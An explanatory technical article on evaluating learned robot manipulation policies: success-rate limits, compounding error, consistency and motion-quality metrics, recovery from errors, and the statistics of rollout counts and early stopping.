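# Measuring the stability, consistency and reliability of learned robots: benchmarks, simulation and runtime monitoring

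## What stability, consistency and reliability mean for a learned robot

A learned robot policy is a program, nearly always a neural network, that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Engineers record demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task, and train the network to reproduce the person's actions. This is called imitation learning, and its simplest form is behaviour cloning. Most of this work concerns manipulation, such as picking up, folding, sorting and assembling objects. The largest policies, vision-language-action models (VLAs), build on a model already trained on large amounts of images and text. They take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, judges that VLAs still fall well short of human reliability, and notes that the lighting, the shape and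 position of an object, and even the phrasing of the instruction can disrupt them.

Researchers mostly grade a policy by its success rate, the share of rollouts that meet a pass criterion. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from starting state to success, failure or timeout. Researchers choose the pass criterion, and their choice can affect the success rate. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) ran four policies on a low-cost arm that had to put a green ball into a basket and leave two red balls alone. A rollout passed if the green ball lay in the basket within 30 seconds. Nine of the 1,340 rollouts timed out with the ball still in the gripper and counted as failures, though some might have passed with a longer time limit.

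A success rate measures how often a robot completes its task, but not whether the robot does the same thing each time, whether it still works when someone moves a lamp, or how long it can run unattended.

### From camera image to movement

A neural network policy controls a robot in a loop. At time *t*, the policy receives an observation from the cameras and joint sensors and predicts a chunk, a short sequence of *h* actions, each a target position or a velocity for the arm. The robot executes the first *k* actions, then the loop repeats with a new observation.

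*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "stale" for the observation a robot relies on while it executes a chunk. How stale the observation gets depends on the policy. In Cowling's tests, the arm took about 30 actions a second. ACT, a network that Cowling trained from scratch, executed 100 actions per chunk, so the arm moved for 3.3 seconds on one observation. The VLAs SmolVLA and π0.5 executed 50, and Diffusion Policy, which builds its actions by gradually cleaning up random noise, executed 24. If the ball rolls away just after an observation, ACT's arm may keep reaching for the old spot for three seconds.

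Nearly every large robot-learning effort since 2023 has used action chunks despite this drawback, because they raise success rates. Lazzati and colleagues tested several explanations on 90 simulated tasks. They found that a demonstrator's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier, presumably because people react with a delay, and that acting on old observations also limits the build-up of error. On these tasks, a policy that issued one action at a time, each based on an older observation, did as well as one that executed whole chunks.

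### Why small errors grow

Errors build up because the network has learned from the situations its demonstrators encountered. A slightly wrong action moves the arm slightly outside those situations, where there is less training data. The next prediction is then likely to be worse, which moves the arm even further from them.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) analyses this compounding-error problem mathematically. It compares a policy's error on the demonstrations with its error when it acts on its own over a task of *H* steps. For discrete choices, such as chess moves or words, earlier theory had shown that the second error exceeds the first by at most a factor polynomial in *H*. The paper proves that for continuous actions the factor can be exponential in *H*, even if the physical system damps disturbances by itself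 and the demonstrator acts smoothly. The proof constructs two systems that an imitator cannot tell apart using the demonstrations alone, and shows that any policy a simple imitator learns will destabilise one of them.

The theorem describes a worst case, and the paper lists ways to avoid it: chunking, policies that sample their actions in more complex ways, and demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations. The theorem doesn't predict how any given arm will behave, but it does show that a small training error doesn't guarantee a small error on the robot.

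### Where chance comes in

The same policy may produce different results when run twice on the same task. One reason is that diffusion policies and many VLAs start each chunk from random noise, so the same image can lead to different movements. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fixed every random setting of a simulator to make the scenes identical and ran the VLA GR00T-N1.5 up to 100 times per scene. The policy's average success rate still varied noticeably between repetitions of the experiment. A policy without sampling should always give the same output for the same input. When it does not, *VTouch++* (2026) points to numerical instability or the limited precision of graphics processors.

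The rest comes from outside. Sensor readings are noisy and delayed, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and state of contact uncertain. A difference of a millimetre at the moment of contact can determine whether the robot grips the object or lets it slip. The person who resets the scene is another source of variation. Cowling's operator had 20 seconds between rollouts to put three balls back by hand.

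Results may vary between runs even in simulation, where there is no human operator. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) re-ran a published policy with its official random seeds and got scores that differed from the posted ones by more than 27% on some tasks. The paper tentatively attributes this to small differences in how the simulator renders light and shadow, but it did not isolate the cause.

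### Three properties that a success rate leaves out

*Consistency* is how similar outcomes and motions are when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. Suppose two policies each succeed in 60% of rollouts over ten object positions. The first always succeeds at the same six positions and always fails at the other four, while the second has a 60% chance of success at every position. An engineer can deploy the first policy by keeping objects out of the four positions where it fails, but the second has no such positions to avoid. Cowling's arm was closer to the second. In each of twelve comparisons, the same trained network attempted the same ten placements twice, and 40 of the 120 outcomes changed between the two passes. If success had been random at each pair's average success rate, 44 would have been expected to change.

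*Stability* is how little a robot's success and behaviour change when conditions shift slightly or a run goes on for a long time, whereas consistency is measured with everything held fixed.

*Reliability*, as defined in classical engineering, is the probability of working without failure or human help for a stated time or number of tasks, under stated conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires any reliability claim to come with a definition of failure, an operational envelope (the conditions in which the system is supposed to work) and documented evidence. A 92% success rate reported on its own lacks the first two and may also lack the third.

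Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a high success rate doesn't make the other properties redundant, because two systems with equal averages can fail in quite different ways. The exception is a system that always succeeds, which is trivially consistent. Their argument seems right for robots, because even Cowling's best cell had only 37 successes in 40 rollouts, on one easy task at positions inside the area that the demonstrations covered.

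### Nominal, perturbed and edge-case conditions

Nominal conditions are those a policy was trained for and is expected to encounter. A perturbation is a controlled change to the scene, the sensors, the robot or the instruction that leaves the task the same. A policy can succeed far less often under perturbation. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that a policy trained only on nominal views succeeded in 91.1% of simulated rollouts with the usual cameras and 16.8% with changed ones.

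The line between nominal and perturbed conditions is less clear in a real room. Cowling recorded demonstrations at about 500 lux and ran the main tests in the room's ordinary light, which was roughly half that level. The success rates could be called nominal because the arm was tested in the room's usual light, or perturbed because it was trained in brighter light. If a success rate is reported without its conditions, readers have to guess which it is.

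Edge cases are rare but possible conditions under which a policy may fail. Unlike a perturbation, which a tester chooses and whose effect can be measured, an edge case may be something nobody has thought to list. Rabanser and colleagues point to a car-safety standard, ISO/PAS 21448, that addresses "unknown unsafe scenarios", in which every component works as designed but the system still fails. Such cases barely change average performance. A condition that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts has about a 2% chance of appearing in a test of 200.

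### What an average does over ten steps

Suppose a step works 95% of the time, and a job consists of ten such steps in a row with no way to recover from a failed one. If the steps fail independently of each other, the job succeeds with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If a robot completes each step 95% of the time and steps fail independently, it completes a ten-step job about 60% of the time and a twenty-step job about 36% of the time. To complete the ten-step job 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time, which means cutting its failures per step by a factor of ten. A robot that continuously repeats a 30-second task with a 95% success rate fails on average once in twenty tasks, so someone has to help it about every ten minutes.

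The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, which may not hold. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components that fail together. They have groups of AI agents in mind, but the same concern applies to ten steps that share one camera and one network. With 95% success per step, the ten-step job can succeed anywhere from 50% of the time, if no run contains more than one failing step, to 95%, if all the failures fall in the same runs (because the lamp was off, say). Only repeated runs of the whole job can show the actual rate. Agia adds that behaviours which work well alone often fail when chained, because one step can leave the scene in a state that the next cannot handle.

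Recovery also matters, since one independent retry per step would raise the job's success rate from 60% to about 97.5%. Real policies sometimes recover. In 23 of ACT's 150 successes in Cowling's main comparison, the gripper missed the ball the first time it closed. But in 79 of the 1,340 rollouts, the arm knocked the ball out of play, which made a retry impossible.

### The control engineer's "stability"

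Control theory uses "stability" in an older and stricter sense. A system is stable if it returns to its set point after a disturbance, as a drone returns to its height after a gust. Exponential stability means that a disturbance of size *d* shrinks to at most *C*ρ*ᵗd* after *t* steps, for some constant *C* and some ρ below 1. Engineers can sometimes prove that a system has this property, and they may want the same proof for a learned robot.

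In practice, a robot can meet one of the two meanings without meeting the other. In 282 of Cowling's 1,340 rollouts, the arm never started. Its motors held the starting pose, typically to within a few degrees, because the policy's commands stayed close to that pose. A control engineer might call such an arm stable, even though it never picked up a ball.

Proofs of the stricter kind rarely cover large vision-based policies because they require an equation for how the system moves, a measurable state, and a bound on how strongly the controller reacts when that state changes. A VLA receives pixels, and moving either a lamp or a cup can change thousands of their values. Contact changes the dynamics abruptly. π0.5 has about 4.1 billion weights, so a useful bound on its reactions is unlikely.

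Even when the state is fully known, a policy that imitates a stable expert can be unstable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that this can happen under stable dynamics when the policy predicts one action at a time. It also proves that predicting fairly short chunks of actions restores stability, provided that the physical system damps disturbances on its own. This condition is hard to meet in manipulation, since a cup that slips out of a gripper does not drift back into it. Simchowitz and colleagues show that without such damping, every method that learns from demonstrations alone has exponential error in the worst case, so stability mostly has to be measured.

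### Four dimensions, and what physical action does to them

Rabanser and colleagues offer the most developed scheme for what to measure. They surveyed how systems are judged in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control, and found the same concerns under different names. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way when run repeatedly under identical conditions. Robustness is whether it degrades gracefully or fails abruptly when conditions leave the nominal range, so it overlaps with stability as defined above. Predictability is whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety is how bad the consequences are when it does. The scheme uses twelve metrics to measure these four properties. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" to cover all four, which is looser than the classical probability, and they state that they are not redefining the term.

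Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They treat safety as a separate, hard constraint because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

The team tested 15 language models as software agents, not robots, on two benchmarks, running each task five times. One benchmark had research tasks that involved web browsing and files, and the other had airline customer service tasks. Accuracy rose far more than reliability over two years of model releases. It is not yet known whether robot policies follow the same pattern, and the metrics need some reworking before anyone can test this.

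A robot's consistency score mixes variation in the policy with variation in the room and in how the operator resets the scene, because a table-top, unlike a database, cannot be restored exactly before every run. In the software tests, robustness to faults partly means retrying after an error, which takes an agent a few seconds. Gao and colleagues observe that a physical failure may damage an object or leave the robot somewhere from which its plan cannot continue. To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after it had finished. With a robot, the warning has to come before the failure, and a policy that outputs only motions does not report confidence, so separate programs called runtime monitors are used to provide the warning.

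Safety changes most in the move from software to robots. In the software tests, a language model read the record of each run, looked for broken rules and graded the harm as low, medium or high. The harm a robot arm does depends on its force, its speed and who is standing nearby, and a list of commanded actions records little of this. Cowling's arm hit the basket in 25 rollouts, the table in 19 and a camera in 4. The success rate doesn't distinguish these collisions from a missed grasp, such as the gripper closing a centimetre to the left of the ball.

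## Measuring how alike repeated runs are

To measure consistency, a tester runs the same task several times under the same conditions and compares the runs. The simplest comparison covers only whether each run succeeded. A fuller one also covers how the robot moved, since its movements can differ quite a lot between two successful runs.

### Consistency of outcomes

Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and calculate *p*, the share of those runs that succeed. They define outcome consistency over *T* tasks as

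C = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)².

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task therefore scores 1 if the robot always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Because a robot that fails at everything gets a perfect consistency score, the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

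A related measure is the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this chance is pᵏ, which researchers average over tasks. The chance that at least one run succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Rabanser and colleagues found a gap between these two numbers in software agents, which often failed when they repeated a task they had solved.

Suppose two policies each average 80% success over ten tasks. Policy A always passes the same eight tasks and always fails the other two, while Policy B passes each task 80% of the time.

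| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| Chance of five successes in a row | 80% | 33% |
| Chance of at least one success in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |

Policy A is easier to deploy in most settings because an engineer can give its two failing tasks to a person, whereas someone has to check every run of policy B. Policy A's failures are also easier to debug because they happen every time.

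If a failed attempt does no damage and the robot can tell that it has failed, however, policy B can try again, and a second attempt raises its success rate to 96%. Retrying never helps policy A, so policy B may well be the better choice for a task like picking socks out of a bin.

The score also depends on what the tester counts as one task. If the ten tasks are ten positions of the same cup, and the tester logs them all as "pick up the cup", each policy has a single task with *p* = 0.8 and scores 0.36. The score reflects the difference between the policies only if the tester repeats each position and keeps the results for each one separate.

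With *K* runs per task, measured consistency is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K on average, so the bias is larger when there are fewer runs. Policy B would score about 0.49 with five runs per task and 0.68 with two. Multiplying the measured variance by K/(K − 1) removes the bias. For Cowling's 120 repeated placements, counting each placement as a task, this correction lowers the consistency from 0.67 to 0.33.

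### Measuring the motion

A software agent's run is a list of separate actions, so Rabanser and colleagues can compare two runs by counting the edits needed to turn one list into the other. A robot moves continuously during a run, and researchers usually summarise that movement in a few numbers.

Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025), in *RoboEval*, use path length and jerk. Path length is the total distance the gripper travels, which is the sum of its movements between successive time steps:

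L = Σ ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖,

where xₜ is the gripper's position at step *t*. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. With a time step of Δt, its average over a run is

J = mean of ‖xₜ₊₃ − 3xₜ₊₂ + 3xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖ / Δt³.

Both measures also work with joint angles instead of gripper positions. High jerk means abrupt motion, which puts stress on the arm and wears it out faster.

*Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) adds total gripper movement, the sum of all changes in the gap between the two fingers. An arm that drops an object and grasps it again will have a higher total. The paper also records duration, in simulated time so that a slow computer doesn't make the robot look slow. Its third measure is the 95th percentile of jerk, which reveals short, violent movements that an average would hide.

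Jerk values are hard to compare between laboratories because the formula divides by the cube of the time step. A one-millimetre error in a single position reading can change the numerator by up to three millimetres. This produces up to 3 m/s³ of false jerk at 10 readings a second, and up to 375 m/s³ at 50 readings a second. In *FRAME*, a software library of robot metrics, Wagh and Rudrasamudram (2026) give the same warning about their own smoothness measures, which use second differences and changes in curvature. They recommend filtering noisy data first and reporting the sampling rate with the result.

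Higham and colleagues measure how much runs differ using the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the runs from their median. If five runs take 10, 11, 11, 12 and 30 seconds, the median is 11 and the median absolute deviation is 1 second, while the standard deviation is about 8.5. One odd run barely affects the measure, which makes it robust to recording errors. For the same reason, it can fail to reveal the rare 30-second run that an engineer would most want to know about.

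### When a robot still succeeds but moves differently

Higham and colleagues used these measures to check whether a robot that still succeeds under changed conditions also moves as it did before. They tested the VLAs π0.5, VLANeXt and OpenVLA-OFT on tasks from LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark with four suites of ten table-top tasks. The changed conditions came from LIBERO-Plus, which alters things like the camera position, the lighting and the instruction's wording.

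Each policy attempted every original task 50 times and nearly every altered version twice. For each task, the team averaged each measure over the successful runs only and calculated the percentage change from the original conditions. The figures below are the median changes over the ten tasks of the Spatial suite when the camera moved. "Spread" is the median absolute deviation.

| Policy | Success rate | Duration | Mean jerk | 95th-percentile jerk | Spread of duration | Spread of jerk |
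|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 69.7% | +22.5% | +24.1% | +48.7% | +142% | +160% |
| VLANeXt | 68.0% | +4.2% | +3.2% | +12.8% | +58% | +22% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 43.4% | +15.6% | +35.3% | +68.7% | +317% | +122% |

With the original cameras, all three had succeeded in at least 97.8% of runs. The success rates of π0.5 and VLANeXt fell by about the same amount, but π0.5's remaining successful runs were much slower and jerkier than before. Its gripper movement rose by 37.8%, compared with 2.5% for VLANeXt. In one of π0.5's successful runs, the arm dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate. LIBERO's pass criterion counts this the same as a clean placement.

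Motion can also change when the success rate hardly does. Changing the backgrounds in the Spatial suite lowered π0.5's success rate only from 98.8% to 97.1%, but gripper movement in the successful runs rose by 26.4%. In the Long suite, π0.5 succeeded slightly more often with changed backgrounds (96.9%) than with the original ones (94.6%), but its mean jerk rose by 8.2%.

These results don't show that VLANeXt is steadier in general. In the Object suite, moving the camera raised VLANeXt's gripper movement by 43.0% but barely changed π0.5's. The percentages also compare each policy only with itself, so a policy whose jerk rises by 24% may still move more smoothly than one whose jerk rises by 3%.

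The team next checked whether lost success predicts changed motion. They had 63 combinations of policy, suite and type of change, and calculated rank correlations between the loss of success and the change in each measure:

| Measure | Correlation with lost success |
|---|---|
| Gripper movement | 0.56 |
| 95th-percentile jerk | 0.54 |
| Duration | 0.52 |
| Mean jerk (gripper) | 0.43 |
| Mean jerk (joints) | 0.40 |
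| Path length (joints) | 0.20, not significant |
| Path length (gripper) | −0.03, not significant |

Conditions that lowered the success rate more also tended to disturb the successful runs more, but the link is moderate. Even the highest correlation, 0.56, accounts for only about 31% of the variation in ranks. Path length changed little under most conditions. An arm that takes longer over roughly the same route, and opens and closes its gripper more, is probably hesitating and re-grasping more than taking detours.

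Moving the camera increased the spread of duration, jerk and gripper movement for every policy in every suite tested. In the Spatial suite, the spread of gripper movement rose by 335% for π0.5, 38% for VLANeXt and 452% for OpenVLA-OFT. Some of the extra spread must come from differences between camera set-ups, rather than from inconsistency within a single set-up, because the runs with moved cameras pool nearly 40 set-ups per task. Separating these effects would take many runs of each set-up, and the team ran only two.

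### The effect of studying only successes

Some changes made successful runs more alike. In the Goal suite, changed lighting reduced the spread of gripper movement by 28% for π0.5 and 21% for VLANeXt. Higham and colleagues point out that this apparent improvement may come from discarding the failures.

Suppose a robot completes a task 50 times out of 50. In 40 runs it grasps the object at once and takes 10 seconds, and in the other 10 it misses, tries again and takes 16 seconds, for an average of 11.2 seconds. When the lights are dimmed, every retry fails. The success rate drops to 80%, and the remaining successes all take 10 seconds. The robot has lost the ability to recover from a miss, but it looks faster and more consistent if only the successful runs are measured.

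Alternatively, the lighting may really make the policy produce a narrower range of movements. The data on successes can't show which explanation is correct, and Higham and colleagues leave the question to future work.

The same effect weakens comparisons between policies with very different success rates. When the robot started from a changed pose, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 148 of 700 Spatial runs, and those were probably the easy ones. The comparison of π0.5 with VLANeXt under moved cameras is more reliable because the two kept nearly the same share of their runs. All these results come from simulation, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment on a physical arm.

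### Scoring the quality of a run

RoboEval has eight simulated two-armed tasks, such as lifting a tray or packing a box. It measures jerk, path length and how closely the two arms move together, and it counts collisions, slips and completed stages. Its averages for policies include failed runs, which avoids the selection effect. But a policy that moves aimlessly until the time limit will have a long path, so path length is partly another measure of failure.

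Wang and colleagues found that the policy with the highest success rate on a task led in only 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures. When packing a box, π0.5 succeeded in 54% of runs and ACT in 48%, a difference within the margin of error. But ACT's jerk was a quarter of π0.5's, and its gripper travelled 1.7 metres, compared with 4.6 for π0.5. On a block-stacking task, GR00T and Diffusion Policy both nearly always failed, but GR00T's arms hit the robot's own body 23.6 times per run, compared with twice per run for Diffusion Policy.

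Low jerk does not necessarily mean good control. ACT had the lowest jerk of any policy on all eight tasks, including a cube handover that it completed only 8% of the time. Its jerk was also lower than that of the people who recorded the demonstrations, although even the fastest policies took 3 to 10 times as long as those people. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower jerk to smoothing in the way policies generate actions, while a person steering a robot makes many small corrections. An arm that never moves has no jerk, so the rollouts in which Cowling's arm never started would score as almost perfectly smooth.

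Wagh and Rudrasamudram found a similar problem on the SO-101, a low-cost open-source arm. SmolVLA succeeded in five of ten runs and π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, in none, but their smoothness scores were nearly identical (0.59 and 0.58, where lower is smoother), probably because π0 moved towards the object correctly and then missed the grasp. Smoothness was more informative in simulation, where two policies that pushed a block to a target with similar success (66.0% and 63.7%) differed in smoothness by about 24%. Wagh and Rudrasamudram acknowledge that demonstrating the gap between success and motion quality statistically would require a wider range of tasks.

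All of these measures leave open how much each one should count. Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Eval-Actions*, put the question to people. Ten experts watched videos of real robot arms, some under human control and some running learned policies, and graded each run from 1 to 10 for completion, smoothness, visible collisions and speed. The experts largely agreed with each other: the rank correlation between one expert and the rest was 0.91 on average. Liu and colleagues then compared three simpler scores with the experts' average grade:

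| Score | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Success or failure | 0.53 |
| Physical measures with hand-picked weights | 0.78 |
| Physical measures with weights fitted to expert rankings | 0.90 |

A yes-or-no label can't correlate perfectly with a ten-point scale. In the graded collection, 37.4% of runs were failures. At that failure rate, the correlation would be about 0.84 even if the experts had graded every success above every failure. It was actually 0.53, so they graded a fair number of failures above successes, perhaps because a robot that moves cleanly and just misses the goal can look better than one that reaches it clumsily.

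The 0.90 shows that a formula can reproduce experts' grades, but the experts graded the same qualities that the formula measures, and *Eval-Actions* doesn't test whether robots whose runs get high grades fail less often later. Liu and colleagues also trained a vision-language model, AutoEval, to grade runs from video and joint data. Its grades had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the experts', and it recognised success correctly 90.6% of the time. Those figures fell to 0.71 and 80% on unfamiliar tasks with unfamiliar arms, so a laboratory would have to check AutoEval against its own experts before relying on it.

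### Failure and recovery on a low-cost arm

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, looked at what happens after something goes wrong. They trained four policies on 100 demonstrations per task and ran each policy 20 times on each of four tasks: moving a pen, sorting coloured blocks, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. Of the 320 runs, 139 succeeded.

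They conclude that unstable execution is the main source of failure. Unstable grasps and repetitive, unproductive movements each occurred in more than 90% of every policy's failed runs. But the categories overlap. Although the method assigns one main cause to each failure, the percentages for ACT add up to 300%. ACT's most common problem, in 98% of its failures, was acting on a wrong idea of the scene, such as carrying on after a missed grasp as though the robot held the object. The counts don't show that bad grasps caused the failures, even though they were present in nearly all of them, because a robot that has misjudged where the block is will also grasp it badly.

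Yu and Qiu also measured how often a policy recovered from an error without help:

| Policy | Average success rate | Recoveries / opportunities | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56.25% | 8 / 26 | 30.8% |
| Wall-X | 51.25% | 8 / 39 | 20.5% |
| ACT | 33.75% | 2 / 31 | 6.5% |
| SmolVLA | 32.5% | 1 / 31 | 3.2% |

Yu and Qiu argue that policies with comparable success can differ substantially in recovery, but their results give this little support. The two more successful policies recovered eight times each, and the two less successful ones twice and once. The table suggests that recovery and success go together, which is unsurprising, since a recovered run can count as a success.

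### When varied motion is useful

A robot that recovers from errors will have less uniform runs than one that doesn't, because each retry adds time, jerk and gripper movement. When packing snacks, π0.5 succeeded in 11 of 20 runs and recovered from an error six times. If those six recoveries were in separate runs, it would have succeeded only five times without them. An engineer who selected policies for uniform motion might well reject a policy that recovers from errors.

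Rabanser and colleagues accept a version of this objection. They note that an agent that explores several ways of solving a task may cope better with unexpected obstacles, and they let users leave the similarity of action sequences out of the overall score. In their tests, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can do the same thing in more ways.

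The objection is weaker when applied to outcome consistency. Varied motion may help a robot reach its goal, but a factory or kitchen is unlikely to benefit from uncertainty about whether the robot will reach it. Varied motion can also cause problems, because people working next to an arm need to predict where it will go. In a narrow space, an unusual path may end in a collision even if the robot normally completes the task.

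Whether a variation between runs is useful depends on what it responds to. The arm should take a different path if the cup has moved. If the cup is in the same place, a different path may still be a sensible reaction to a slip partway through, or it may serve no purpose. A tester can separate these cases by repeating each scene exactly, recording slips and retries, and calculating the spread of the runs that had neither.

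## How many trials a claim needs

Every success rate above comes from a limited number of rollouts, so it depends partly on luck. In Yu and Qiu's tests, π0.5 packed the snacks in 11 of 20 runs, but another 20 runs of the same policy could easily have given 8 successes or 14. If we treat each rollout as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias, we can calculate how large the effect of luck may be.

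### The interval around a success rate

Suppose a policy has a true success rate *p* and its rollouts are independent. Over *n* rollouts, the measured rate p̂ varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate, which gives the 95% confidence interval

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The interval is widest at 50% success, where its half-width for n rollouts is 0.98/√n. That is about 10 percentage points for 100 rollouts, 14 for 50 and 22 for 20. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many rollouts. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) round the half-width to 1/√n when the success rate is between 25% and 75% and there are at least 36 rollouts.

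The formula is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. For a policy that succeeds 20 times out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the policy could never fail. The Wilson interval instead contains every true success rate that would make the measured result unsurprising. It gives 84% to 100% for this policy, and 80% to 97% for Cowling's best cell, which had 37 successes in 40 rollouts.

Readers can't calculate a confidence interval for a success rate without knowing the number of trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands and found that only 70 state how many trials a success rate is based on.

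### Choosing between two policies

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) had a two-armed robot flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. Policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 rollouts (83%) and policy B in 11 of 17 (65%). They used a Bayesian calculation to estimate the probability that B is actually the better policy.

The calculation starts by assuming that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the plausible rates follow a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, so A's rate follows Beta(16, 4) and B's follows Beta(12, 7). When a computer draws many pairs of rates from these two distributions, B's rate is higher in 11% of the pairs.

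Similar success rates can support very different conclusions depending on the number of trials. If A succeeds in 5 of 6 rollouts and B in 6 of 9, the chance that B is better is 28%. If A succeeds in 150 of 180 and B in 110 of 170, that chance is less than one in a thousand.

An 11% chance of being wrong may be acceptable to an engineer who has to install one of the two policies today and can switch later, but it is too high for a researcher who wants to claim that A's training method is an improvement. The figure also depends on the starting assumption that the two rates are unrelated. If A and B are versions of the same network, their true rates are probably close, and the chance that B is better is higher than 11%.

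A common shortcut is to check whether the two confidence intervals overlap, but this can miss a real difference. If one policy succeeds in 120 of 200 rollouts and another in 140 of 200, their intervals overlap, running from 53% to 67% and from 64% to 76%. But a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.04, significant at the usual 5% level.

### Telling 60% from 70%

A tester can work out in advance how many rollouts a comparison needs. This requires two choices: the significance level, which is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. The usual choices are 5% and 80%. For true success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of rollouts per policy is about

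n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

| True success rates | Rollouts per policy |
|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |

Few experiments on real robots run close to 356 trials. Snyder and colleagues put the usual number at 10 to 60 per setting, and many experiments are at the low end of that range. Wagh and Rudrasamudram ran each policy 10 times on their arm, Yu and Qiu ran 20 rollouts per task, and the pancake policies had 17 to 23 rollouts each. With 10 to 25 rollouts per policy, the chance of detecting a gap between 60% and 70% is about 8% to 12%.

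Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 20 rollouts per policy, the measured gap must reach about 30 points to be significant, so a significant result would overstate a true ten-point gap by a factor of about three.

Snyder and colleagues tested Octo, an open-source policy, in a toy kitchen where it had to put a carrot on a plate. It succeeded in 68 of 100 rollouts when extra objects appeared in a fifth of the scenes, and in 59 of 100 when they appeared in two fifths. None of the statistical methods the team tried could detect a difference between the two success rates. If those percentages were the true rates, even an ideal test given them in advance would need about 500 rollouts per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

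### When a robot never fails

Suppose a robot completes *n* independent rollouts without a failure. If its true failure rate is *q*, the probability of such a streak is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this probability equal to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *q*, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, which gives the rule of three, q ≈ 3/n. Twenty rollouts without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 15%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 rollouts without a failure.

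The ten-step job required each step to succeed 99.5% of the time. Showing that a single step reaches that rate takes about 600 rollouts without a failure. If each rollout takes 30 seconds and each reset another 20, that is more than eight hours of testing. One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of rollouts, so the tester would then need about 950 rollouts in total.

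A tester who restarts the count after a failure, without changing the policy, will eventually get a long enough streak of successes from almost any robot. Restarting is legitimate if the engineers have changed the policy, because the earlier rollouts tested a different one. The bound covers only the conditions of the test, so 600 clean rollouts in daylight don't bound the failure rate at night.

### Stopping a test early

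Rollouts on a real robot arrive one at a time, so a tester can check the results along the way and stop once a difference becomes significant. This is called peeking, and it makes false positives more common. If two policies are equally good, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. Each extra check adds another chance of error, so five evenly spaced checks raise the false-positive rate to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. Adding a few rollouts to an inconclusive test and then testing again has the same effect.

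Snyder and colleagues confirmed this in simulation. When they ran Barnard's test, a standard method for comparing two success rates, after every rollout, the false-positive rate exceeded the 5% limit. They designed an alternative, STEP, that keeps the total false-positive rate below the limit even when the tester checks after every rollout.

Before the test, the tester chooses a limit on the false-positive risk, say 5%, and a maximum number of rollouts, say 50 per policy. STEP spreads the 5% evenly over the 50 rounds, allowing 0.1% per round. For each round in order, a computer calculates how likely two equally good policies would be to reach each possible pair of success counts without the test having stopped earlier. Because nobody knows the policies' actual success rate, it repeats the calculation for about 100 possible rates. It then makes as many pairs as possible stopping points without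 exceeding the total risk allowed so far at any of these rates.

The computer finishes all this before the robot moves. The tester then runs each policy once per round, looks up the two success counts, and either stops or continues. If round 50 passes without a stop, the comparison is undecided.

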